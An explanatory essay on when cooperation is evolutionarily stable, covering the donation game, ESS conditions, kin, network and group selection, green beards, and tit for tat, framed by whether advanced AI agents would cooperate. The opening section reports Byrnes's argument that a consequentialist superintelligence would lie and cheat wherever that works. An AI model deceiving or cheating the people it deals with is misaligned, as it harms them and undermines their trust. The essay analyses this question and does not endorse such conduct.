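# Whether advanced AI agents would become cooperative, and when cooperation is evolutionarily stable

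## The question, the basic games and what evolutionary stability means

Cooperation means accepting a loss to benefit another party, or doing one's part in a joint task when one would gain by shirking. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether advanced AI agents would cooperate. Some hold that intelligent agents will cooperate because cooperation wins in the long run, while others think an agent that calculates its interests well will cooperate only as long as it benefits from doing so.

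*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the hopeful view of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. It treats cooperation as the state into which complex living systems settle, and defection, which means benefiting from others' cooperation without contributing to it, as a breakdown like cancer. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes takes the opposite view in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). Byrnes considers a consequentialist agent, one that picks actions by searching for whatever best brings about the outcomes it wants. Such a search will turn up lying and cheating wherever they work, so the agent is ruthless unless its designers prevent it, and Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to do that. Byrnes exempts today's language models because they get most of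 their abilities by imitating people. In this account, people are mostly not ruthless because evolution gave them social instincts.

Both sides appeal to evolution but draw opposite lessons from it. Evolutionary theory has an exact account of when helping survives competition from cheats, and in the simplest case that account counts against the hopeful view.

### Behaviour, strategy and motive

The word "cooperative" can describe behaviour, a strategy or a motive. Cooperative behaviour is a single act in which one party gives something up and another benefits. A cooperative strategy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation it may face, such as "always help" or "help those who helped last time". A prosocial motive is wanting another's good for its own sake.

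These are easy to confuse. Suppose a shopkeeper gives every customer the right change. The shopkeeper's rule may be "never cheat" or "never cheat a customer who could notice", and the two rules produce the same behaviour as long as all the customers can count. Even a shopkeeper who never cheats anyone may act from goodwill, habit or fear of hell. The honesty is instrumental cooperation if it lasts only as long as it serves the shopkeeper's other goals, and a cooperative disposition if it doesn't depend on working out each time whether it serves them. A person can have that disposition with or without much warmth towards the customers.

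The difference matters in practice for AI. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways greater intelligence might make a machine behave better: it could find good behaviour useful, it could have lasting benevolent dispositions, or it could value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that each is either insufficient or unlikely to come about unless designers deliberately build for it. Evidence that a machine behaves well because it finds doing so useful is not evidence that it has benevolent dispositions or values human welfare for its own sake.

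Biologists draw a related distinction between why a trait evolved and how it works inside the animal. A parent who sits up all night with a sick child wants the child to get well. People have such wants because ancestors who had them left more surviving descendants, but the parent isn't thinking about descendants, and the love is still real. A babysitter who works purely for the money has a selfish motive, but the work helps raise someone else's children, perhaps instead of having any. Costs and benefits in evolutionary models are measured in offspring, not in what anyone wants, so a proof that selection favours helping doesn't show whether the helper cares, calculates or follows a fixed response. For an AI system, the closest equivalent of evolutionary history is training, and the closest equivalent of the animal's inner workings is the computation that training produced.

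The dispute therefore divides into two questions. The first is when cooperation is stable, meaning that agents who cooperate do at least as well as agents who cheat. The second is whether an artificial agent would become cooperative, given how people build and train it. Answering one does not answer the other, because cooperation could be stable among a kind of agent that nobody ever manages to train, and agents who cheat could displace a cooperative agent that a developer did manage to train.

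### The donation game

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study the problem. It is named after a story about two arrested suspects who can each gain by informing on the other. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

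The donation game is the simplest version. A cooperator pays a cost c and the other player receives a benefit b, with b larger than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. It remains the standard test case for theories of cooperation, and *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) still uses it as the benchmark. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs to the player choosing the row are:

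| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

Two cooperators each receive 3 and lose 1, for a net payoff of 2. Two defectors get nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gets 3. Whatever the other player does, switching from cooperation to defection saves exactly 1, the cost of helping. The condition that b exceed c also matters, because if the two were equal, mutual cooperation would yield no more than mutual defection. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* points out that no strategy could then make cooperation a best reply, however much of the past it took into account.

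Now put many players together in a well-mixed population, one in which any two individuals are equally likely to meet. Let x be the fraction who cooperate. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x, so the average payoffs are

cooperator: 2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1

defector: 3x

or, in general, bx − c and bx. Everybody collects the same benefits from the cooperators in the population, but only the cooperators pay. Defectors are ahead by c at every value of x. When 90 percent cooperate, cooperators average 1.7 and defectors 2.7. When only 10 percent do, cooperators average −0.7 and defectors 0.3. The defectors in the second population are much worse off than the cooperators in the first, but that comparison has no effect on who reproduces. Individuals compete with the others around them, and there the defectors always come out in front.

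The gap is slightly wider in a small population because a cooperator cannot receive its own gift. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the payoffs for i cooperators among N individuals as b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c for a cooperator and bi/(N − 1) for a defector. The difference is c + b/(N − 1), or about 1.03 for a population of 100 with the example's values of b and c. This gap does not depend on i, so cooperators cannot reduce it by becoming more common. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) likewise finds that a cooperator's deficit is the same in every state of the population.

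The average payoff across the whole population is (b − c)x, which in the example is 2 when everybody cooperates and 0 when nobody does. Selection therefore drives the population from its highest average payoff to its lowest. This contradicts the common picture of evolution as steady improvement. Nowak explains that the theorem that average fitness rises under selection assumes each type has a constant fitness, whereas in this game fitness depends on the mix of types in the population. The result is also a problem for the claim that cooperation wins in the long run, because selection eventually eliminates cooperation in the basic game with nothing added.

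The constant gap is a simplifying feature of the donation game that not every prisoner's dilemma shares. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The defectors' lead therefore varies with the share of cooperators in the population, but it never disappears.

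### Evolutionarily stable strategies

In a 1973 paper, the biologist John Maynard Smith and the theorist George Price asked why animal contests so often end in display and so seldom in serious injury. They needed a test for which patterns of behaviour could last, and proposed the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, explained that once everyone in a population plays an ESS, a mutant (a rare individual playing any other strategy) cannot outdo them. The players don't have to be rational or even aware that they are playing a game. Animals inherit their strategies, and the payoffs are offspring.

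Write E(S,T) for the payoff to an individual playing S against one playing T. Then S is an ESS if, for every alternative T, one of two things is true:

1. E(S,S) > E(T,S), or
2. E(S,S) = E(T,S) and E(S,T) > E(T,T).

Under the first condition, residents do better against residents than mutants do. Under the second, mutants and residents do equally well against residents, but residents do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

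The two parts of the definition come from comparing average payoffs when mutants are rare. Suppose mutants make up a small fraction ε of the population. Residents then average (1 − ε)E(S,S) + εE(S,T), and mutants average (1 − ε)E(T,S) + εE(T,T). When ε is tiny, nearly all encounters are with residents, so the terms multiplied by 1 − ε determine which strategy does better. Encounters with mutants matter only if those terms are equal, and the second condition covers that case.

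"Always defect" passes the stability test at the first step, because a defector among defectors earns E(D,D) = 0 and a lone cooperator among them earns E(C,D) = −1. A mutant that cooperates some fraction p of the time earns −p, which is also below zero for any p above zero. "Always cooperate" fails at the same step, since E(C,C) = 2 and a lone defector among cooperators earns E(D,C) = 3.

An ESS need not be good for anyone. A population of defectors is stable with a payoff of 0. Its members would each earn 2 if they all switched to cooperating, but none gains by switching alone. Stability also depends on which other strategies are available. "Always defect" is unbeatable in a single round between strangers, but when the same players meet repeatedly, they can use strategies that respond to past behavior, and its stability has to be checked again against those.

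### Replicator dynamics and the Moran process

The ESS test concerns a population that has already settled. To follow a population as it changes, theorists most often use the replicator equation, in which each strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. For the donation game, Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, reduce it to

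dx/dt = −c x(1 − x)

which is negative whenever the population contains both types. They also solve it exactly: from a starting share x₀, the cooperators' share at time t is x₀ / [x₀ + (1 − x₀)e^(ct)]. With c = 1, a population that begins with 99 percent cooperators is down to half after about 4.6 units of time and to less than half of one percent after 10. The benefit b appears nowhere in the formula. Raising it from 3 to 300 would make the loss a hundred times sadder without slowing it at all, because in a well-mixed population the benefits fall on cooperators and defectors alike. The equation has two readings, as Traulsen and Hauert explain. Individuals may reproduce in proportion to their payoff, or they may live on and copy the behaviour of those who are doing better. The mathematics is the same for genes and for habits, which is one reason to think it could apply to software.

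The replicator equation treats the population as infinitely large and leaves out luck. The Moran process, which comes from population genetics, puts luck back. The population has a fixed size N. At each step one individual, more probably a fit one, produces an identical offspring, and the offspring takes the place of an individual picked at random. The fitness of each individual is 1 − s + sπ, where π is its payoff from the game and s, the intensity of selection, sets how much the game matters compared with everything else in life. Without mutation the process can end in only two ways, with everyone a cooperator or everyone a defector, and the useful quantity is the fixation probability, the chance that a given type takes over. If the game made no difference, a single mutant would take over with probability 1/N. For the donation game with weak selection, Traulsen and Hauert find that i cooperators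 take over with probability

i/N − (i/N) × ((N − i)/N) × (c + b/(N − 1)) × Ns/2

which is always below the neutral value i/N. Take N = 100 and s = 0.001. A lone cooperator among defectors then has a 0.95 percent chance of taking over, and a lone defector among cooperators 1.05 percent, against a neutral 1 percent. With selection this faint the contest is close to a coin toss. In a related process based on imitation, they find that the cooperators' chance falls to zero as selection becomes strong.

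Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, note that a Moran step can also represent learning, where an individual picks a teacher, with successful ones more likely to be picked, and tries to imitate it. They add that a harmful mutant sometimes prevails by chance. No strategy in a finite population is therefore completely safe. Calling a strategy evolutionarily stable describes the direction of selection but doesn't guarantee where a particular small population will end up.

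### Resisting invasion and spreading when rare

A strategy may resist invasion once everybody plays it and still be unable to spread when few do. *Cooperators Unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations* (2010) distinguishes two problems for any theory of cooperation: how a cooperative act can spread where there were originally only defectors, and what hinders the spread of cheats among cooperators. The ESS conditions address only the second.

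A small change to the donation game can make the outcome depend on how many cooperators there are at the start. Suppose a defector who exploits a cooperator loses 2.5, while the cooperator's payoff stays the same. Exploiting a cooperator now yields 0.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from cooperating, so cooperation is an ESS. Defection is also still an ESS, because defecting against a defector yields 0 and cooperating yields −1. If x is the share of cooperators, they still average 3x − 1 and defectors average 0.5x, so the two are equal when x is 0.4. If cooperators start above 40 percent of the population, they increase until everyone cooperates, and if they start below 40 percent, they die out.

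Nowak grades the success of cooperators by where this threshold lies. If cooperators can resist invasion at all, they are an ESS. If the threshold is below one half, they are "risk-dominant", meaning that more of the possible starting points lead to cooperation than to defection. If it is below one third, they are "advantageous", meaning that in a large population under weak selection, a single cooperator among defectors has a better chance of taking over than the 1/N chance of a neutral mutant. Traulsen and Hauert explain the one third intuitively by noting that, over the course of an invasion, an invader has on average a third of its encounters with its own type and two thirds with the other. Cooperators are most successful when there is no threshold, because they then do better than defectors at every frequency. In the game with the 2.5 penalty, cooperators are stable and risk-dominant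 but not advantageous, so a lone cooperator is less likely to take over than a neutral mutant would be.

Getting cooperation started is a severe problem for animals, because any new trait begins with one or a few mutants. A company that releases thousands of copies of a cooperative AI system at once could start well above the threshold, and the more pressing problem would then be whether the cooperators can keep cheats out.

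Whether cooperators or defectors can invade a population depends heavily on whom they interact with. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (2018) expresses the two tests as inequalities. Cooperators can invade if a rare cooperator, on average across the groups it is likely to be in, does better than defectors surrounded by defectors. Defectors can invade if a rare defector, on average across the groups it is likely to be in, does better than cooperators surrounded by cooperators. In a well-mixed population, a rare cooperator is almost entirely among defectors and does worse than they do. Animals that live beside their siblings do not meet at random, so rare cooperators can sometimes invade.

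## Cooperation among relatives, neighbours and groups

Cooperators lose in a well-mixed population because their help reaches defectors as often as it reaches other cooperators. They do better if they meet one another more often than they would by chance, which biologists call assortment, because more of their help then goes to other cooperators. Assortment arises in families, among neighbours who copy one another, and in groups that seldom exchange members.

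### Hamilton's rule

Suppose each individual has a fraction r of its interactions with others who play its own strategy, and the remaining 1 − r with random members of the population, of whom a fraction x cooperate. Nowak uses this set-up for games between relatives. A cooperator's partner then cooperates with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector's partner with probability (1 − r)x. Only the cooperator pays c, so the average payoffs are

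cooperator: b[r + (1 − r)x] − c

defector: b(1 − r)x

Both lines contain b(1 − r)x, the help that comes from lucky random meetings. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

rb − c

Cooperators therefore do better than defectors whenever rb exceeds c. This is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. The condition doesn't depend on x, so when it holds, cooperators can spread from a single mutant and also keep defectors out. If r is zero, cooperators do worse than defectors by c, as before.

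In families, r comes from inheritance. A child who carries a rare gene almost certainly got it from one parent, and that parent passes it to any other child with probability 1/2. With b = 3 and c = 1:

| Partners | r | rb − c | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full siblings | 1/2 | 0.5 | spreads |
| First cousins | 1/8 | −0.625 | dies out |
| Clones | 1 | 2 | spreads |

Among siblings, a rare cooperator earns an average of 0.5, while the defectors around it get almost nothing. When nearly everyone cooperates, cooperators average 2 and a rare defector only 1.5, because half of its partners are defectors too. Cousins would need a benefit of more than 8 for the same cost. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which the sacrifice breaks even.

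The coefficient r measures only resemblance beyond chance, so the DNA that all humans share does not count towards it. A gene that everybody carries cannot give its carriers an advantage over anyone. The resemblance also need not come from shared ancestry. Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, derive the same inequality and point out that r need only measure how often individuals of the same type meet. The cells of one body have an r of 1, and perhaps copies of one AI model do too.

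Adding r times the partner's payoff to one's own gives the same rule. Against a cooperator, a cooperator then scores (b − c)(1 + r) and a defector scores b − rc, so the difference is again rb − c. The weighting only counts copies of genes, in worker ants as in people, so it does not imply that a sibling cares half as much about its brother as about itself.

### Neighbours on a network

Assortment can also build up among individuals who recognise nobody. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, placed individuals on a network in which each has k neighbours. A cooperator pays c for every neighbour, and each neighbour receives b. At each step a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the gap with their own offspring, with chances in proportion to their fitness. A lone cooperator then has a better than 1/N chance of taking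 over, and a lone defector a worse one, if

b/c > k

Offspring settle next to their parents, so cooperators form clusters. When a cooperator and a defector compete for the same gap, the cooperator therefore has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector. It gains an extra b from that neighbour but loses ck by helping its own k neighbours. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation succeeds on a ring, where k is 2, but fails on a square grid, where k is 4. Ohtsuki and colleagues note that this condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with k in place of 1/r.

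The rule b/c > k assumes a population much larger than k. The formulas in *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) combine to give a threshold for b/c of (N − 2)/(N/k − 2) when everyone has the same number of neighbours. In a population of 100, the threshold is 4.26 instead of 4 with four neighbours each, and 12.25 instead of 10 with ten. If everyone has links to half the population, the denominator is zero and no benefit is large enough. This fits the simulations by Ohtsuki and colleagues, in which b/c > k was necessary but not quite sufficient, and populations of 500 came closer to the rule than populations of 100.

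The number of neighbours is also a crude measure when some ties are stronger than others. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) shows how to calculate the threshold for any network from how far back two individuals' lines of descent meet. If each individual has one partner and their tie becomes very strong, the threshold falls towards 1, however many weak ties there are. Cooperation never succeeds on some networks, such as one made up of two sets in which each member is linked to everyone in the other set and to nobody else.

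Whether cooperation is favoured also depends on who replaces whom. If individuals instead either keep their strategy or imitate a neighbour, in proportion to fitness, Ohtsuki and colleagues find that the ratio must exceed k + 2. Even on a ring, it must then exceed 4, so the example's cooperators, with a ratio of 3, fail there too. If reproduction comes first and the offspring replaces a random neighbour, selection always favours defectors. In that case, a cooperator competes with a defector next to it. The cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same help, but only the cooperator gives anything up. For behaviour that spreads by copying, the imitation rule looks like the closest of these models.

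All these thresholds also assume weak selection. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) still derives its results under that assumption. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* compared its formula with simulations of somewhat stronger selection, but only at a strength of 0.025. The rule b/c > k is therefore a guess when the game's payoffs determine nearly all of an individual's success.

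### Competition between groups

When a population is divided into groups, selection can work on two levels. Defectors do better than cooperators inside any mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster than groups of defectors. Nowak describes a model with m groups of at most n members each, in which cooperators help only their own group. Individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoff, and their offspring stay in the group. When a group reaches n members, it occasionally splits in two, and a randomly chosen group then dies. If it does not split, one of its members dies.

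A single cooperator has to win twice, first inside its group and then, as a whole group of cooperators, against the other groups. With selection of intensity s, its chance of taking over its group is (1/n)[1 − (b + cn − c)s/2], which is below the neutral 1/n. The chance that its group then takes over the population is (1/m)[1 + (b − c)(m − 1)s/2], which is above the neutral 1/m. Selection favours the cooperator if the product exceeds 1/(nm), and for many groups that works out to

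b/c > 1 + n/m

The derivation assumes that selection is weak and groups rarely split. Cooperation does best when there are many small groups. The example's cooperators succeed in twenty groups of ten, where the required benefit-to-cost ratio is 1.5, but fail in twenty groups of a hundred, where it is 6.

Even a little migration between groups makes this condition much harder to meet. If a group takes in an average of μ migrants over its lifetime, the condition becomes b/c > 1 + μ + n/m. For twenty groups of ten, two migrants per group lifetime raise the threshold from 1.5 to 3.5, so a b/c of 3 is no longer enough.

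Nowak notes that the group condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with r = m/(m + n). A reply to the original group model went further, arguing that group selection and kin selection are the same process. According to the summary in Discover's *Group & kin selection*, groups that seldom split have time to become uniform at the gene in question, because all their members come to inherit it from one ancestor. By the time a cooperative group divides, its members are therefore in effect close relatives.

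### Relatives who compete with one another

Animals that stay near their birthplace live among relatives, which raises relatedness, r. But they also compete with those relatives for food and nesting sites. If I save my brother and he then takes the territory that my sister would have had, my genes have gained little.

In the simplest case the two effects cancel exactly, because staying at home makes neighbours rivals to the same extent that it makes them more closely related. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* (Kanwal and Gardner, 2022) starts from this result, which the biologist Peter Taylor had found earlier. Its model has many patches, each with n breeding places. The young help others on their patch survive, then some of them move away, and n of those present on each patch breed. If every youngster moves with the same fixed probability, selection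 favours helping only when c/b is below 1/n, whatever that probability is.

More generally, let a be the degree to which extra survivors intensify competition on the spot, from 0 for none to 1 for completely local competition. If moving does not depend on crowding, the condition becomes

c/b < (r − ar)/(1 − ar)

With a = 0, this is Hamilton's rule. For siblings with b = 3 and c = 1, selection stops favouring helping once a reaches 1/2, even though rb is 1.5, which is greater than c. Relatedness alone is therefore not enough to predict cooperation.

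Bacteria show the same effect. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* cells release an iron-collecting substance that neighbouring cells can use even if they don't make it themselves. Experimenters mixed producers with non-producers. They varied whether one clone (higher relatedness) or two (lower relatedness) founded each culture and, separately, whether more productive cultures contributed more to the next round. Producers did better when a single clone founded each culture and when productive cultures contributed more. Relatedness mattered less when every culture contributed equally, because cells then competed mainly with others in the same culture.

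Kanwal and Gardner also show how the cancellation can fail. If the young leave crowded patches more readily than empty ones, which selection favours in their model, the extra survivors move away instead of displacing their relatives at home. Limited movement then promotes helping, and their simulations, with 50,000 breeders each, gave the same result. A similar cancellation can occur between groups. *The cancellation effect at the group level* points out that existing models of group selection let every group compete equally with every other. If a thriving group mostly displaces neighbouring groups that are its own offshoots, it loses much of its advantage.

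### When Hamilton's rule can be trusted

In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson argued in *Nature* that the theory built around Hamilton's rule requires restrictive assumptions, including weak selection and effects that add up between pairs. The following year, more than a hundred biologists signed a reply that defended the theory as entirely general. Part of the disagreement is over what to call "kin selection". Nowak and colleagues reserve the term for animals that recognise their relatives and treat clustering in space as a separate mechanism, while Kanwal and Gardner count living near relatives as a basic form of kin selection. On both definitions, cooperators gain because they interact with other cooperators.

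The part that matters here concerns b and c. Suppose two cooperators who help each other both gain an extra 0.8, as two people carrying a table manage more than twice what one could. Between strangers this is still a prisoner's dilemma, since cheating a cooperator yields 3 and cooperating yields 2.8. Among cousins rb is 3/8, less than c, and the rule predicts that cooperation dies out. But the cooperators' lead is now

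rb − c + 0.8[r + (1 − r)x]

which for cousins is negative when cooperators are rare and positive once they exceed three quarters of the population. A lone cooperator fails, as the rule predicts, while an established population of cooperators resists cheats, which the rule misses.

Defenders of Hamilton's rule can keep it valid by redefining b and c as statistical averages over the current population. The rule then always gives the right direction of change, but b and c shift as cooperators become more or less common, so their current values do not show where the population will end up. Hamilton's rule is a sound forecast when costs and benefits are fixed and additive and local competition is taken into account. When cooperators achieve more together than separately, the forecast has to be based on the full payoffs.

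### Green beards and their imitators

Hamilton also imagined a gene for helping that does not depend on kinship, which the biologist Richard Dawkins named the green beard. *Selfish genetic elements* defines it as a gene that gives its carrier a visible label, the ability to recognise that label in others, and a tendency to help whoever has it. Carriers could then have an r of 1 at that gene while being unrelated in the rest of the genome.

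Cooperation based on a visible tag, such as a green beard, is vulnerable to mutants that have the tag but don't help. Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, studied populations with several possible tags, in which individuals interact only with others who have the same tag. Cooperators with a red tag prosper until red defectors appear and take over. Eventually a few blue-tagged cooperators arise, whom the red defectors cannot exploit, and they prosper until blue defectors appear. Cooperation based on any one tag always collapses, but it can repeatedly start again under another.

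How much of the time cooperators are in the majority depends on how easily they escape to a new tag. Let u be the rate of mutations that change only the behaviour and v the rate of those that change behaviour and tag together. Under weak selection and rare mutation, cooperators are more abundant on average if

b/c > 1 + 2u/v

If people learn their tags and habits, and every combination is equally easy to invent, this condition becomes b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1) for K tags. Two tags require a benefit-to-cost ratio above 3, and with very many tags any ratio above 1 is enough. Separate genes for tag and behaviour make escape much harder, because two mutations have to coincide. In Traulsen and Nowak's version, with a tag of ten genetic bits and a mutation rate of one in a thousand per bit, the benefit would have to be about 200 times the cost.

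A green beard is safer from cheats if the label and the help are physically the same thing. *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* (Wu and Han, 2026) describes a gene for a sticky surface protein that makes yeast cells clump together. Making the protein slows growth in normal conditions, but the clumps protect the cells in them from acid. Cells without the gene are cheats, since their presence in an acidic culture reduces the number of producers, but they stick poorly. In an equal mixture of cheats and cells engineered to make the protein, the producers made up over 80 percent of the clumped cells after 36 hours and under 20 percent of the free-floating ones. When cheats started as about one in a hundred cells, acid reduced their share further.

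The exclusion is only partial. When Wu and Han mixed cheats with wild-type yeast, many of the cheats got into the clumps. Cheats also get into the groups that slime moulds form. *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* describes how starving amoebae gather into a single body, in which about 80 percent become spores and the other 20 percent die forming the stalk that helps the spores disperse. Different strains can join the same body, and some produce more than their fair share of the spores.

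## Reciprocity, reputation and punishment

Kinship cannot explain why people return favours to unrelated neighbours. The biologist Robert Trivers argued in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971) that when the same individuals keep meeting, a cheat can lose more in future help than it saves by not helping now. He applied the idea to cleaning partnerships between species, birds' warning calls and human friendship, and proposed that gratitude, guilt and moral anger evolved to regulate the exchange of favours.

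### Tit for tat

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs for a tournament in which each program played 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of the others. The shortest program, tit for tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) point out in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* that tit for tat had the highest average score without beating a single opponent head to head. It won because both players scored well in its matches. They add that the result depended on which programs were entered, since a more lenient one that retaliates only after two defections in a row would have won if anyone had submitted it.

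Axelrod and W. D. Hamilton put the idea on a firmer footing in 1981 by asking when tit for tat is stable. Suppose that after each round of the donation game there is another with probability w, the continuation probability. The average number of rounds is then 1/(1 − w), or ten when w is 0.9. With b = 3 and c = 1, the average total payoffs to the player choosing the row are:

| | Tit for tat | Always cooperate | Always defect |
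|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| **Always cooperate** | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| **Always defect** | 3 | 30 | 0 |

Two tit-for-tat players earn 2 each per round, which makes 20. A defector exploits a tit-for-tat player once, for 3, and gets nothing afterwards. A rare defector among tit-for-tat players thus earns 3 while everyone around it earns 20. In general, tit for tat resists defectors when (b − c)/(1 − w) is greater than b, which simplifies to

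w > c/b

In the example, the players' chance of meeting again, w, must be greater than one in three. A player could also alternate between defecting and cooperating, but that earns only about 11 against tit for tat, and it loses its advantage at the same value of w as constant defection. Axelrod and Hamilton showed that if neither constant defection nor alternation does better against tit for tat than tit for tat itself does, no other strategy does. The condition on w is Hamilton's rule with w in place of r.

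Tit for tat is harder to establish, because a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 in every match. In a well-mixed population of tit-for-tat players and defectors, where x is the share playing tit for tat, tit-for-tat players average 20x − (1 − x) and defectors average 3x. These averages are equal when x is 1/18, so tit for tat spreads once it exceeds about 5.6 percent of the population. The general threshold is c(1 − w)/[w(b − c)], which rises to one half if w falls to 0.5.

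Rare tit-for-tat players do better than the defectors around them if more than 1/21 of their matches are with their own kind. For cousins, this fraction r is 1/8, which was too low for unconditional help but is high enough for reciprocity to start. Once tit for tat is common, it can persist among unrelated players.

All this assumes that nobody knows when the last round will be. If both players know, nothing deters them from defecting in the last round. Since both will defect then whatever happens earlier, nothing deters them from defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that this argument can fail if the players' strategies are too simple to count the rounds.

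### Why cooperation comes and goes

Tit for tat keeps out defectors but not unconditional cooperators. In the table, tit for tat and "always cooperate" each earn 20 against themselves and against each other, so tit for tat meets neither ESS condition against "always cooperate". Because the two strategies behave identically in these matches, the share of unconditional cooperators can drift up or down by luck.

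Defectors benefit from this drift. If a share y of the population cooperates unconditionally and the rest play tit for tat, everyone earns 20, while a rare defector earns 3(1 − y) + 30y. The defector earns more than 20 once y is above 17/27, or about 63 percent. A population of reciprocators can therefore become exploitable without any change in how its members treat one another.

Other strategies share this weakness. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, proved that no pure strategy (one that leaves nothing to chance) is evolutionarily stable in this game. Pure strategies fail the strict ESS test because a match between two copies always follows the same course, and the strategy's instructions for every other course go unused. A mutant that differs only in the unused instructions earns exactly as much as the residents,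 so selection cannot remove it.

Defectors are also open to drift, just as unconditional cooperators can drift into a population of reciprocators. "Suspicious tit for tat" defects in the first round and then copies its partner, so among defectors it always defects and can spread by drift. A mutant that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner loses 1.9 on average against a defector, but it draws a suspicious partner into cooperation and earns 17. This mutant can invade once about a tenth of the population plays suspicious tit for tat rather than always defecting.

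*In and out of equilibrium I* (2016), also by Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen, shows that if w is large enough, such paths lead out of every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Some harmless mutant can always drift in and give a second mutant an advantage. In their 2018 simulations, García and van Veelen let strategies grow to any complexity. In one run, with 512 individuals, a w of 0.75 and the example's payoffs each raised by 1, the average payoff rose and fell repeatedly as cooperation spread and collapsed. Many earlier simulations were too short to show the collapse. One found that cooperation emerged among defectors, but most of its runs lasted only 200 generations.

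García and van Veelen conclude that more sophisticated strategies do not stop the cycles, and that the amount of cooperation depends more on how new strategies arise than on how sophisticated they are. This counts against the idea that cooperation would become permanent if reciprocators were clever enough. However, their result concerns populations that change by blind mutation and selection, and doesn't cover agents that foresee the drift and take care to stay able to retaliate.

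Complexity costs can make the decline faster than drift alone would. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) notes that tit for tat is more sophisticated than unconditional cooperation and may have a higher complexity cost. If so, selection favours unconditional cooperators as long as there are no defectors. The same cost protects defectors, since a suspicious player among them bears the cost of a memory it never uses. *In and out of equilibrium II* (2019) finds that with small complexity costs, mutants must exceed some minimum share of the population to displace "always defect", while none of the more cooperative equilibria is safe from two-step invasions.

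### Mistakes

Real players sometimes defect by accident or misread what a partner did. If Alice and Bob both play tit-for-tat and Alice defects by mistake, Bob retaliates in the next round, while Alice copies Bob's earlier cooperation. Alice then retaliates in turn, and they keep alternating. In each round one gets 3 and the other loses 1, so they average 1 each instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating. A second mistake can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Over a very long game, the four possible combinations of moves become equally common, and the average payoff is 1 however rare the mistakes are.

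Generous tit for tat avoids long feuds by sometimes cooperating after a defection. Call the probability of forgiving g. A defector then earns 3 in the first round and 3g on average in each later one. Forgiveness is safe as long as

g < 1 − c/(wb)

which is 0.63 in the example. Hilbe and colleagues report that, in simulations where strategies respond only to the partner's last move, evolution often leads from constant defection to tit for tat and from there to the generous version. Strict retaliation gets cooperation going, and forgiveness does better once most partners are cooperative.

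Another solution is win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov. A player repeats its last move if it got at least the payoff for mutual cooperation, and otherwise switches. If Alice and Bob both use this strategy and Alice defects by accident, she earns 3 and defects again, while Bob loses 1 and switches to defection. Both then get 0 and switch back to cooperation. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reported in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) that the strategy did unexpectedly well in simulations with mutation and selection. It also exploits the unconditional cooperators who undermine tit for tat. After one accidental defection against such a partner, a win-stay, lose-shift player gets a higher payoff and keeps defecting.

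The weakness of win-stay, lose-shift is that it cooperates with defectors every other round, giving them 3 each time. With w = 0.9, a defector earns about 15.8 against it, still less than the 20 that win-stay, lose-shift players each earn against one another. But the strategy resists defectors only if b/c exceeds 1 + 1/w, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. To spread among defectors, it needs 5/9 of the population, ten times the share that tit for tat needs.

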